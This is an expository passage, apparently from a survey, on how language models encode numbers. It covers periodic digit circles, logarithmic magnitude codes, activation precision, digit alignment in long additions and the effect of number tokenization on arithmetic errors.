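Bolton and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.5-2B contains periodic codes, which give the same value to numbers that differ by a fixed amount, called the period. A code with a period of 2 records only whether a number is even or odd. Several groups have found periodic codes in pretrained models, along with a second code for a number's approximate size. The precision of these codes affects which carries a model can get right.

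### Digits and numbers on circles

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked for a separate circle for each digit. In base b, the digit t has the position

circle_b(t) = [cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)]

On a circle of base-10 digits, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, and 9 is next to 0. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B the numbers up to 2,000 and recorded the vector at each number's last token. They trained probes on 1,800 of the numbers to turn this vector into a point on each digit's circle. On the other 200, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all layers from the third on. Probes for most other bases were right 20% of the time or less. Probes that used a single circle for the whole number were right less than 1% of the time, but they had a harder task, because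 neighbours on a circle with 2,000 marks are only 0.18° apart.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the vector of a whole number a as a combination of a straight line and several circles:

h_a = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T_1), sin(2πa/T_1), …, cos(2πa/T_k), sin(2πa/T_k)]

C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations, and the T's are the periods, chosen to be 2, 5, 10 and 100. The linear term a stretches the circles into a helix.

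The number 347 has these positions on the two kinds of circle:

| Circle | Position of 347 | Angle | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds digit | 3 out of 10 | 108° | (−0.31, 0.95) |
| Tens digit | 4 out of 10 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| Units digit | 7 out of 10 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| Period 2 | 1 out of 2 | 180° | (−1.00, 0.00) |
| Period 5 | 2 out of 5 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| Period 10 | 7 out of 10 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) |
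| Period 100 | 47 out of 100 | 169° | (−0.98, 0.19) |

The circle with period 10 is the same as the units-digit circle. None of the helix's four periods distinguishes 347 from 247, so only the linear term could do that. Placing 347 on the helix is an extrapolation, because Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the positions of number vectors along their main direction of variation break sharply at 100.

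Both groups tested whether the models use these circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J the sum a′ + b and replaced the vector of a′ with the helix's approximation of the vector of another number, a. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of a + b by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the real vector of a and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses to add small numbers.

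The result for digit circles is weaker. Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and turned one digit's circle by 180°. Turning the circle for the 7, for example, should change 375 to 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random number would be right 0.1% of the time. The circles clearly matter, but the model may also store the digits in other ways, or may have passed them on before the third layer, where Levy and Geva intervened.

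### Codes shared between models

Models from different developers have very similar periodic codes. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the input vectors (embeddings) that eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families assign to number tokens. The same 63 frequencies were the strongest in all eight. The researchers then trained probes that score every candidate number r from 0 to 999 with a set of sine waves,

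score(r) = Σ_j x_j · A_j · sin(φ_j + f_j r)

where x_j is the jth feature that the probe extracts from the activation, and the probe also learns the amplitude A_j, phase φ_j and frequency f_j. In most layers of the six models they tested this way, the probes identified over 90% of numbers that they had not seen in training, in ordinary sentences as well as in sums.

A periodic pattern in a model's number embeddings doesn't mean the model can tell digits apart. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in simple word embeddings, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in text. They trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's last digit from its embedding. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0% for guessing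 and 100% for perfect accuracy. A transformer reached 85%, while an LSTM, an older type of network, stayed near 0% despite having a stronger peak at period 10. The LSTM's embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the ten groups overlapped.

The transformer's code depended on how numbers occur in text. When Fu and colleagues swapped the numbers in each passage for those of another passage, κ fell from 85% to 29%, though the peaks remained. Training on long additions also produced a usable code, because each token of the answer is a sum from which the model has to drop the thousands:

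result token = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

Training on additions that fit into single tokens did not reliably do so.

### Adding by turning dials

When numbers are represented as points on a circle, adding them means adding their angles. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* that this works without a separate carrying step. If each sine and cosine pair forms one complex number, multiplying the encodings of two numbers component by component gives the encoding of their sum.

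Each circle can be pictured as a dial with marks from 0 to 9. A number's position on the dial for column i is the number divided by 10^i, minus any full turns. For 147 + 255, the dials give

| Dial | 147 | 255 | Sum | Without full turns | Result digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1000 | 1.47 | 2.55 | 4.02 | 4.02 | 4 |
| Period 100 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 10.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Period 10 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 2 |

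The hundreds dial ends at 4.02 because it includes the columns to its right. In general, the pointer for column i ends at t_i + Φ_i, the raw sum plus the carry potential, again with full turns dropped. A noisy angle would therefore cause the kind of error that Wen and colleagues describe. One mark is 36°, so their noise of 0.05 is 1.8°.

With a separate circle for each digit, the tens digits of 147 and 255 are at exactly 4 and 5, which add up to 9, so the carry has to come from somewhere else. Levy and Geva's probes can't show whether models have these circles or dials, because the probes could have succeeded with either. On a dial, the pointer for a number with tens digit 4 lies between 4.0 and 4.9. A probe could learn to turn the dial back by 0.45 marks, and the nearest mark would then always be the right digit. The helix includes a dial with period 100, but only for numbers below 100.

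Long cascades of carries are hard to read from a single dial. On the dial for the ten-thousands column, 4999 + 5001 and 4999 + 5000 end only 0.0036° apart. But addition can still be exact when the dials are imprecise. Old electricity meters have a row of similar pointer dials, and when a pointer is very close to a mark, the person reading the meter checks the next dial to the right to see whether the pointer has passed the mark. If the hundreds dial for 147 + 255 seems to show 3.98, the tens dial at 0.2 shows that the true position is just above 4. If the next dial is also too close to 0 to tell, the reader has to look further right, and for 4999 + 5001 they have to go all the way to the units dial.

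With this check, each dial needs to be accurate only to half a mark, or 18°, which is ten times the noise that Wen and colleagues estimated. A model with dials of that quality would have enough precision to add correctly, so its errors would mean that it compares the dials unreliably or not at all. This explanation is only a possibility, because no experiment has shown that pretrained models have a full set of such dials for long numbers.

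Encoding numbers on circles could also explain the parity effect in multiplication. On a circle with ten marks, spaced 36° apart, an error of 25° is enough to turn a digit into its neighbour. The same error doesn't change the parity on a circle with period 2, where even and odd are 180° apart. Qwen3.5-2B writes one digit per token, so a period-2 code could apply to each digit separately. Multiplication is harder to do on circles. Kreitner and colleagues show that each circle of a product depends on many circles of both factors, so no simple rotation rule works.

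### Approximate size

The second code places numbers roughly on a logarithmic scale, on which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested this with 26 numbers from 1 to 1000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The title refers to the finding that people notice differences in proportion to size, so that telling 100 from 110 is about as hard as telling 10 from 11. Cacioli measured the distance d between the vectors of every two numbers and fitted

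d = a + b · |log n_1 − log n_2|

In Llama's best layers, this explained 83–88% of the variation in distances, compared with 14–32% for the ordinary difference between the numbers. In Cacioli's comparison, the logarithm of a number's size accounted for 55–63% of the variation and its number of digits for 8–15%.

This shows that the size code is more than a count of digits, but it provides little evidence about how the code compares with the circles. The numbers 347 and 912 have the same number of digits but quite different positions on the circles. Of the 17 test numbers from 10 upwards, 16 end in 0, so the units circle could contribute little to the distances between them. Cacioli planned to look for remaining periodic patterns only if the size scales fitted poorly, and they did not.

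It is also unclear how much the models use the code. Cacioli changed Llama's activations along the direction that best predicted size while the model compared two quantities. At layer 5, this affected the answers about four times as much as changes in random directions did. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was barely larger than that of random changes.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) measures how precisely a linear probe can recover a number's size. The researchers trained probes on several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict log₂ of numbers in ordinary or scientific notation, such as 580 or 5.7 × 10². With a fixed prompt format, the best probe for Mistral-7B had an R² above 0.998 and a median relative error of 2.3%. On numbers from real scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose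 to 19%. The researchers suggest that numbers in papers have many different roles, which the model may encode in different ways. A probe trained on only one of the two notations also did much worse on the other, so 2.3% is probably too optimistic for numbers in general.

The researchers also asked the models which of two numbers in different notations is larger. Probes trained for this comparison were right 93% to 99% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 50% to 70%. But the probes were trained on the task, while the models saw just one example. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models averaged 92%, so much of the gap seems to come from unfamiliarity with the task. Adding the probe's objective to the training raised the average to 95%, which suggests that a better internal comparison also helps somewhat.

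### What a relative error of a few percent means

A relative error grows with the number. If it stayed the same at every size, the probes' errors would be as follows.

| Number near | Error of 2.3% | Error of 19% | A difference of 1, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 23 | 190 | 0.1% |
| 10⁶ | 23,000 | 190,000 | 0.0001% |
| 10¹² | 23 billion | 190 billion | 0.0000000001% |

An estimate of 4.6 trillion that is accurate to 2.3% puts the true value between about 4.5 and 4.7 trillion, so the leading digit must be 4. The same accuracy determines the leading digit of most numbers of any length, because only about 18% of numbers spread evenly on a logarithmic scale lie within 2.3% of a point where the leading digit changes. With an error of 19%, the leading digit is almost never certain unless the estimate, in scientific notation, starts with a number between 1.24 and 1.68.

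A carry that depends on a distant column needs far more precision. 4999 + 5000 is 9999 and 4999 + 5001 is 10,000, a difference of 0.01%, and each additional 9 in the cascade makes the difference ten times smaller. An estimate accurate to 2.3% can't tell even these four-digit sums apart. A size code therefore can't determine even the leading digit when the sum is close to a boundary such as 10,000, and cascades affect the leading digit only near such boundaries.

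The two codes could complement each other. A circle with period 100 gives the last two digits, which leaves candidates 100 apart, and a size estimate that is off by less than 50 identifies the right one. With an error of 2.3%, this works up to about 2,000. But near one million, about 460 numbers with the same last two digits lie within the margin of error, so the model needs a separate code for the middle digits. Models that read long numbers as several tokens can store these digits at different positions, each with its own vector.

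The errors of real models partly fit this division. When Llama-3-8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers differed from the right one by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Levy and Geva expect wrong answers to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833 to be numbers such as 823 or 633 more often than 831 or 834. If the model had added approximate sizes, most errors would have been small and changed the units digit. Some of these errors could also be missed carries, since a missing carry into the tens column changes the answer by exactly 10, which would explain 823 but not 633.

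Levy and Geva argue that a digit code is also more robust to noise. A 1% error turns 120 into about 121 if the model stores the number as a magnitude, but the same error is too small to change any digit if the model stores each one as a position on a circle.

In multiplication, Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. The model may represent a number's overall size internally, but a model that got the first digits right one at a time would make equally small relative errors.

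### Whether inaccurate codes cause wrong answers

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, looked for a connection between imprecise number embeddings and errors in addition. They used a sine-wave probe to recover the numbers 0 to 999 from their embeddings, where each number is a single token. For most models, the probe was nearly always right. They then took the sums a model got wrong, all with operands below 500, and checked how many contained an operand that the probe misidentified.

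| Model | Sums wrong | Share of wrong sums with a misidentified operand |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05% | not reported |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% |

These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how many of all sums contain such an operand. One can calculate this for Llama 3 1B, because the misidentified numbers were 0, 4, 977 and 999, and only 4 could be an operand in the addition problems. About 0.4% of all sums contain a 4, but 4.6% of the wrong ones do, which is more than ten times the share. In subtraction, where 977 and 999 could also occur, about 0.6% of all problems contain one of the numbers, compared with 0.39% of the wrong ones. For this model, misidentified numbers are therefore linked to errors in addition,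 but they appear in only a small part of those errors.

Kadlčík and colleagues found evidence that irregular embeddings cause some arithmetic errors. In Llama 3 1B, they took the four numbers whose embeddings didn't fit the sinusoidal pattern of the others and adjusted those embeddings to fit. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in additions with one of these numbers as an operand or result, and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplications. Most of the errors remained, and they describe the scale of the test as anecdotal.

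OLMo 2 32B is the exception. Its embeddings hardly resemble sine waves and the probe does poorly on them, yet the model gets 99.95% of the additions right. Either it encodes numbers precisely in another form, or its later layers build a better encoding from the embeddings. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a precise encoding of numbers.

Štefánik and colleagues examined how models encode the result of a calculation instead of its operands. In Llama 3.2 3B, sine-wave probes recovered the correct result more often when the model went on to answer correctly than when it erred. The same difference would appear if the model had computed a wrong result for any other reason, so it doesn't show that the errors began with an imprecise encoding.

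They also tried to correct wrong answers by moving the activation h towards a vector e_y that the probe reads as the correct result y:

h_new = α h + (1 − α) e_y

With the best layer and the best α, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Because the method supplies the correct answer, it shows that the model can use a result in this code, but not that the model had worked out the result and encoded it badly. In the same study, leaving out layers that disturbed the sinusoidal pattern improved accuracy in four of six cases, a result that doesn't depend on knowing the answer. All these interventions were on multiplication and division, where carries are only part of the difficulty.

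### Numbers longer than one token

Most of this evidence comes from numbers that fit into a single token or have at most four digits. Fu and colleagues studied numbers that span several tokens, in models with up to 671 billion parameters. They report near-perfect probes for the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, but these remainders depend only on the last digit.

Štefánik and colleagues tested numbers from 10³ to 10¹⁸ in a Llama model with one billion parameters. They tried to recover each token of a number from the vector at its last token. Accuracy was 99% for the token just before the last, which usually holds three digits. It dropped quickly in numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token before the last. The vector at the end of a long number therefore contains little beyond its last few groups of digits.

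This doesn't have to limit addition, because attention can also collect digits from the earlier tokens. It does mean the model can't treat an 18-digit number as one precise quantity stored in one place, so to add two such numbers it has to find the matching groups of digits in both. None of these studies tested whether imprecise codes cause the errors in adding numbers that long.

### Rounding inside the computer

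The number format used to store a model's activations can also limit precision. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 binary digits of precision, or between two and three decimal digits. In this format, carry potentials of 0.9999 and 1.0000 both become 1. The 32-bit format float32 can distinguish them, but its precision runs out after about seven decimal digits.

*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examines how large a transformer has to be to do arithmetic at different precisions. Constant precision uses the same number of bits per value for any input length, while under logarithmic precision the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to number every position in the input. Network depth is fixed in both cases. The table gives the required width, where n is the number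 of digits.

| Task | Constant precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | at most proportional to n² | constant |
| Adding many numbers | more than any polynomial | constant |
| Multiplying two numbers | more than any polynomial | at most proportional to n² |

A network can add two numbers even at constant precision because it can work out the carries with simple yes-or-no decisions, as in carry lookahead, instead of storing the carry potential as one number. Adding many numbers requires counting. A network that could do it could also tell whether more than half of a list of ones and zeros are ones, and a known result shows that networks of fixed depth, constant precision and reasonable size can't solve that problem.

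The theorems therefore don't explain why pretrained models fail on sums of two long numbers, because a suitable network exists at both levels of precision. They don't clearly apply to the sums of up to 11 numbers in the study by Baeumel and colleagues either, because the impossibility result is about problems that grow without limit. For a fixed number of operands, a network could repeat the addition of two numbers. It is also unclear which of the two levels a real format belongs to. The precision of bfloat16 is fixed at 8 binary digits, but these are enough to number all the columns of a 100-digit sum.

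Feng and colleagues' experiments on adding two numbers are consistent with this. Small transformers trained from scratch stayed above 94% accuracy up to 32 digits in both bfloat16 and float32. For sums of three binary numbers, accuracy fell sharply in bfloat16 at lengths of 7 to 10 digits but remained high in float32. Such a gap doesn't follow from the theory for three short numbers, so the lower precision may have made the task harder to learn.

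Rounding the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from bfloat16 to 4 bits lowered its accuracy on all tasks tested, by nearly 20% on the longer sums of three numbers. But rounding the weights also changes what the model has learned, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of less precise computation. Comparing bfloat16 with float32 activations, with the weights unchanged, would isolate it better.

Rounding can cause individual errors, such as the five multiplications that Sah's circuit got wrong only in 16-bit arithmetic. But the error from a single rounding step is too small to explain most of the noise in Qwen3-4B's addition. Wen and colleagues estimated that noise at 0.05, more than ten times the largest error from rounding a value near 1 to bfloat16. Small rounding errors could, however, add up over many layers.

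## Keeping digits in their columns when numbers are long

A model that represents every digit precisely can still get a sum wrong by adding digits from different columns. To write the digit for column i, a model that reads one digit per token has to find the column-i digit of each operand. This is called the alignment problem, and it is hard because a digit's column is the number of digits that follow it, which a model reading from left to right can't determine until the operand ends.

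Take a sum of a 12-digit and an 11-digit number:

483920175626 + 71504938213 = 555425113839

The second number starts with a 7 in column 10, but the same 7 would be in column 3 if the number had stopped after 7150. When the model processes the 7, it can attend only to earlier tokens, so the vector there can't contain the column. The model has to work out the columns later, at the end of the number or while it writes the answer. If it lined the numbers up at the left, it would treat the second one as 715049382130 and answer 1198969557756.

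The table counts token positions from the start of the sum, ignoring spaces. The last column gives the token whose vector the model uses to write the answer digit.

| Column i | First number | Second number | Model writes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 (token 1) | none | token 25 (=) |
| 10 | 8 (token 2) | 7 (token 14) | token 26 |
| 5 | 1 (token 7) | 9 (token 19) | token 31 |
| 0 | 6 (token 12) | 3 (token 24) | token 36 |

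In every row, the matching digit of the first number is 24 tokens back, and that of the second, if there is one, is 12 tokens back. In general, if the second number has n digits and the answer has L, the distances are

first number: n + L + 1

second number: L

These distances are the same for every column but change with the lengths of the numbers. The matching digits of the two operands are n + 1 tokens apart, so an error of one in the model's estimate of n would shift one operand by one place.

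Two equally long numbers are easier to align because the fifth digit from the left in one always matches the fifth in the other. Bie and colleagues used only sums of equally long numbers and still found thousands of misaligned answers. In every model except GPT-5, nearly all of these answers matched the result of adding the numbers with the first one shifted too far left. They suggest this happens because people usually write the longer number first.

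### How attention could find the matching digit

An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and gives more weight to better matches. Many pretrained models, including Llama and Qwen, rotate both vectors by angles that depend on their positions, so the match can depend on distance as well as content. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, a 2026 study of these rotary encodings, proves that a single attention layer can fetch a token by either its offset or its content, but the two require different mechanisms. A digit's content alone can't identify its column, since the same ten digits occur in every column.

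The simplest way to find the digits in a column is to attend at a fixed distance. In the example, one head could look 24 tokens back and another 12 throughout. Two 20-digit numbers with a 20-digit sum would need distances of 41 and 20, so the model has to adjust the distances to the lengths of the numbers. It may never have learned the right distances for lengths that are rare in training. If one distance were off by one, the model would read the neighboring digit of that operand in every column, which would fit the many misaligned answers in which almost every digit is wrong.

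Alternatively, the model could count from the end. Column 5 of the 12-digit number is its seventh digit from the left, because 12 − 5 = 7. For each operand, the model must count the digits exactly and then subtract. The method fails if the count is wrong, or if the model has learned to find columns only up to a certain number.

The model could also keep track of the last digit it used in each operand and move one place to the right. If it starts in the right place, this works at any length. But the answer contains sums of digits, not the operands' digits, so the model has to pass its place in each operand from one answer token to the next inside its activations. If it identifies that place by the last two digits there, it can confuse it with another place where the same pair occurs. On average, a given pair occurs elsewhere about 0.1 times in a random 12-digit number and about once in a random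 100-digit number. Such an error would misalign only the digits after it, so Bie and colleagues' test would usually not detect it.

Long numbers also make it harder for a head to concentrate on one digit. Suppose that the right digit's attention score is higher than that of each other digit by Δ, and that the operands have N digits in total. Ignoring all other tokens, the right digit receives the weight

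w = 1 / (1 + (N − 1) e^(−Δ))

With Δ = 5, this is 87% for the 23 digits of the example but only 43% for two 100-digit numbers. The head would then pass on a blend of digits, which could cause the kind of noise that *The Shape of Addition* describes. Blending alone wouldn't shift an operand by exactly one place.

### Position encodings and longer numbers

The idea that transformers fail on long numbers because they lose track of positions comes mainly from experiments on small models trained from scratch. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), Jelassi and colleagues trained models on sums of numbers with up to five digits and tested them on longer ones. Some models used absolute position embeddings, which add to each token a vector for its position in the text. Others used relative position embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens.

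| Six-layer transformer | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Relative positions | 100% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 21.3% |

Jelassi and colleagues explain that a model with absolute positions has to learn the rules of addition separately for each position, so it can't add digits in a position it hasn't trained on. But relative positions didn't reliably solve the problem. A larger model with the same relative encoding reached only 74.6% accuracy at 10 digits.

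The setup also made alignment easier than it is in ordinary text. The models received the whole sum at once, and the researchers padded shorter numbers with blanks to the length used in the test. Matching digits of equally long operands were therefore the same distance apart in training and testing, so the models never had to adjust to a new distance.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, argue that finding a digit's place is a bigger obstacle than the addition. Their Abacus embeddings give each digit a vector for its position within its own number. If numbers are written units first, digits in the same column get the same vector, however long the numbers are. During training, the count starts from a random value, so the model also learns the vectors that longer numbers will need. According to *Principled Understanding of Generalization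 for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024), a 16-layer model trained this way on sums of up to 20 digits could add 100-digit numbers. The method has no trained vectors for positions beyond the range covered by the random starts.

Other work has given models even more help. *From Interpolation to Extrapolation* (2023) interleaves the operands so that matching digits are next to each other. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) has the model write running totals when it adds many numbers. Apart from carries, each digit of a new total then depends on only two others, one in the next operand and one in the previous total.

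*Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) goes furthest by giving the model both operands' digits for the column it is working on, so the model doesn't have to search for them. It also writes the units first, so it doesn't have to look ahead for carries. After training on numbers of up to 12 digits, it still got only about 89% of the 20-digit problems right. This is one run with 200 problems per length, but it suggests that alignment isn't the only obstacle to longer numbers.

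### Four stages of failure in very small models

A model that fails on longer numbers may have several problems at once. Shintani (2026) tried to separate them by repairing one at a time in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, where "OOD" (out-of-distribution) means unlike the training data. Shintani trained tiny transformers from scratch on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. These sums include every combination of two digits and an incoming carry, so a model that fails on three-digit numbers has still seen every single-column step in training. Most experiments used one layer and vectors of 16 numbers, and the last used two layers and vectors of 32.

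The table compares each repair with a control. For the layout repair, the control is the original training, and the test uses the same two-digit sums written in three-digit form, such as 049+007=0056. For the other three repairs, the control received the same amount of other training data, and the test uses three-digit sums with a carry into the thousands, such as 782+289=1071.

| Problem | Repair | Control | With repair |
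|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Sums in three-digit layout | 0.08% | 44.3% |
| Carry flag | Examples targeting the hundreds digit | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Recomposition | Lower digits taught together with the correct upper ones | 39.0% | 58.5% |
| Tens digit | Examples targeting the tens error | 66.4% | 82.2% |

The layout problem is most closely related to alignment. A model with absolute positions got 92% of the two-digit sums right but almost none of the same sums after Shintani added leading zeros. Simplified versions of three place-aware encodings, including one inspired by Abacus embeddings, didn't help. With two of them, the model predicted single characters better when it saw the correct preceding ones, but it still got hardly any complete answers right.

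Training on both layouts helped, but the improvement isn't generalization to a new layout, because the added data contained all 10,000 sums in three-digit form. The model had therefore trained on every sum in the test, and it still got more than half of them wrong. The original model failed partly because a sum in three-digit form is three characters longer, so its last positions use embeddings that were never trained.

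The carry-flag problem comes from an ambiguity in the training data. In a sum of two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit of the answer is always the carry from the tens, either 0 or 1. These sums don't show whether the model should write the carry or add a column of hundreds digits. After the layout repair, the model strongly preferred the digit that matched the carry. The targeted examples reversed this preference, and the share of the model's attention on the lower digits fell from 64–70% to 35–44%. The model then often got the top two digits right, but seldom the whole answer.

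Shintani calls the remaining difficulty recomposition, because the model fails to combine correct upper digits with correct lower ones. Training on the upper digits alone didn't help. Training on the lower digits helped somewhat, and training on the lower digits together with the correct upper digits helped most. The three kinds of training ranked the same way in the two-layer model.

After this repair, when the two-layer model got the top two digits right but the answer wrong, only the tens digit was wrong in 95–97% of cases. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column didn't carry and too high when it did. Shintani describes this as an error that depends on the carry, but random wrong digits would show the same tendency, because correct result digits are usually high in columns that don't carry and low in columns that do. With random operands and random wrong digits, the average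 errors would be about −1.8 and +1.9, compared with the control's −2.1 and +1.3 on sums without a thousands carry. The improvement from the targeted examples is better evidence that the errors depend on the carry, since the repaired model beat the control in 9 of 10 training runs.

The study shows that one accuracy figure can hide several different failures. Its findings apply less to pretrained models, which have seen numbers of many lengths and would not learn from ordinary text that the hundreds digit is only a carry. They could learn a similar false rule for lengths that are rare in training, but Shintani didn't test this. He also padded all operands to equal length, so no model had to align a longer number with a shorter one.

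### Evidence from pretrained models

The evidence that pretrained models misalign digits in long sums comes entirely from their answers. No published study appears to have traced attention or swapped activations in a pretrained model while it misaligned two long numbers. The evidence for the proposed mechanisms comes from small models and from experiments with short operands.

The closest direct evidence comes from *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024), which tested three fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language models on 1,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. Kruthoff looked for heads whose attention moves one digit to the right with each column, which looks like a staircase when plotted.

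| Model | Heads with at least a partial staircase | Accuracy | Accuracy without two of these heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 164 | 33% | 17% |
| Llemma 7B | 190 | 87% | 30% |
| Zephyr 7B | 239 | 85% | 34% |

The models therefore attend to matching digits, and at least some of these heads matter. But Kruthoff tried pairs from the eight most frequent staircase heads until removing one pair reduced accuracy, so a typical pair may matter less. The test also can't show how the heads find their digits. In a sum of two four-digit numbers, matching digits are always five tokens apart, so a head could find them by looking back a fixed distance. Carrying mistakes made up 64% of Llemma's errors and 74% of Zephyr's.

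Kruthoff also trained small models on three-digit sums, and they got only 10–15% of six-digit sums right. Adding just 100 six-digit sums to the training data made them close to perfect. This suggests that a model can learn most of a sound addition procedure from short sums and lack only experience with the longer layout, at least when its training includes the new length.

Alignment also seems to work fairly well at ten digits. In *The Shape of Addition*, most of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits in the middle of the answer were off by one. If the model had added digits from the wrong columns, its wrong digits would be nearly random, and only about 22% would be off by one.

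Studies with shorter operands provide little evidence about alignment. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) found heads that attend mainly to operands and operators, but this doesn't show that they select the right digit in a long number. If models needed a separate group of neurons for every column, like the groups in *Modular Arithmetic*, they might lack one for columns that rarely occur in training, but nobody has tested this on long numbers.

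Models probably have some information about a number's length. Yuchi and colleagues could read a number's approximate size from the vector at its last token, and approximate size is enough to determine the number of digits except near powers of ten. It is not known whether models use this information to align digits.

Even a model that can work out a number's length may not be able to keep its digits in their columns. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The Position Curse*, asked models about short lists, without letting them reason first. Qwen3.5-9B counted the items almost perfectly. With 20 letters, it found the nth letter from the start 83.9% of the time but the nth from the end only 16.1% of the time. So a model can count a list's items correctly and still fail to count back from its end. These were questions in words about letters, though, so the model might still find digits from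 the end when it adds. *Number Cookbook* (2024) tested digits directly by asking pretrained models for the i-th digit of a number, and accuracy dropped significantly as the numbers got longer.

But miscounting doesn't explain the usual shifts very well. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that when Gemma 4 26B miscounted, the most common error was exactly ten too low. If models located digits with a count like this, shifts of ten places should be common. Bie and colleagues' test would have detected such shifts, but most of the shifts it found were of one or three places.

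Explicitly labelling each digit's place seems to help. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn numbers into polynomials before multiplying them, so that 347 becomes 3x² + 4x + 7 and each digit is labelled with its column. With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. The labels may have made the right digits easier to find, but the prompt also prescribed a different method of multiplication, and the models could reason before answering. A better test would add the same labels to a long addition that the model has to answer without reasoning first.

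## How splitting numbers into tokens changes the errors

Before a model reads a number, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. The way it cuts affects how hard it is to keep the digits in their columns. Here are three ways to cut 1234567 + 89123 = 1323690:

| Scheme | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6 · 7 | 8 · 9 · 1 · 2 · 3 | 1 · 3 · 2 · 3 · 6 · 9 · 0 |
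| Groups of three from the left | 123 · 456 · 7 | 891 · 23 | 132 · 369 · 0 |
| Groups of three from the right | 1 · 234 · 567 | 89 · 123 | 1 · 323 · 690 |

Groups cut from the right match the way people write large numbers with commas. The last token always holds the units, the one before it the thousands, and so on. The model can therefore add 1,234,567 and 89,123 token by token, first 567 + 123 = 690, then 234 + 89 = 323, and then the remaining 1. Fu and colleagues' rule for multi-token sums, (a + b + carry) mod 1000, works only if the groups line up like this.

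Groups cut from the left don't line up by place value here. The first tokens are 123 and 891, but 123 stands for 1,230,000 and 891 for only 89,100. To write 132, the model has to add 123, the 8 from 891 and a carry of 1. For the next token, it has to join the remaining 91 to the 2 from 23, then add the resulting 912, 456 and a carry from the units. The sum is 1369, and the model writes 369.

In a number with d digits cut from the left, the kth full token counts in units of

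10^(d − 3k)

so a token's value, like a single digit's column, depends on how many digits follow it. This caused trouble for *IGC* (2025), which adds a calculator module to Llama 3.1 8B. In many cases, a version of the module that lined numbers up at the right failed to learn or did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

*TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, measures how closely a tokenizer's cuts match those made by grouping digits in threes from the right. Its score combines the share of the tokenizer's cuts that are correct with the share of the correct cuts that it makes. On a seven-digit number, grouping in threes from the left scores 0 and splitting into single digits scores 0.5. On a six-digit number, grouping from the left scores 1, because both directions give the same groups when the length is a multiple of three.

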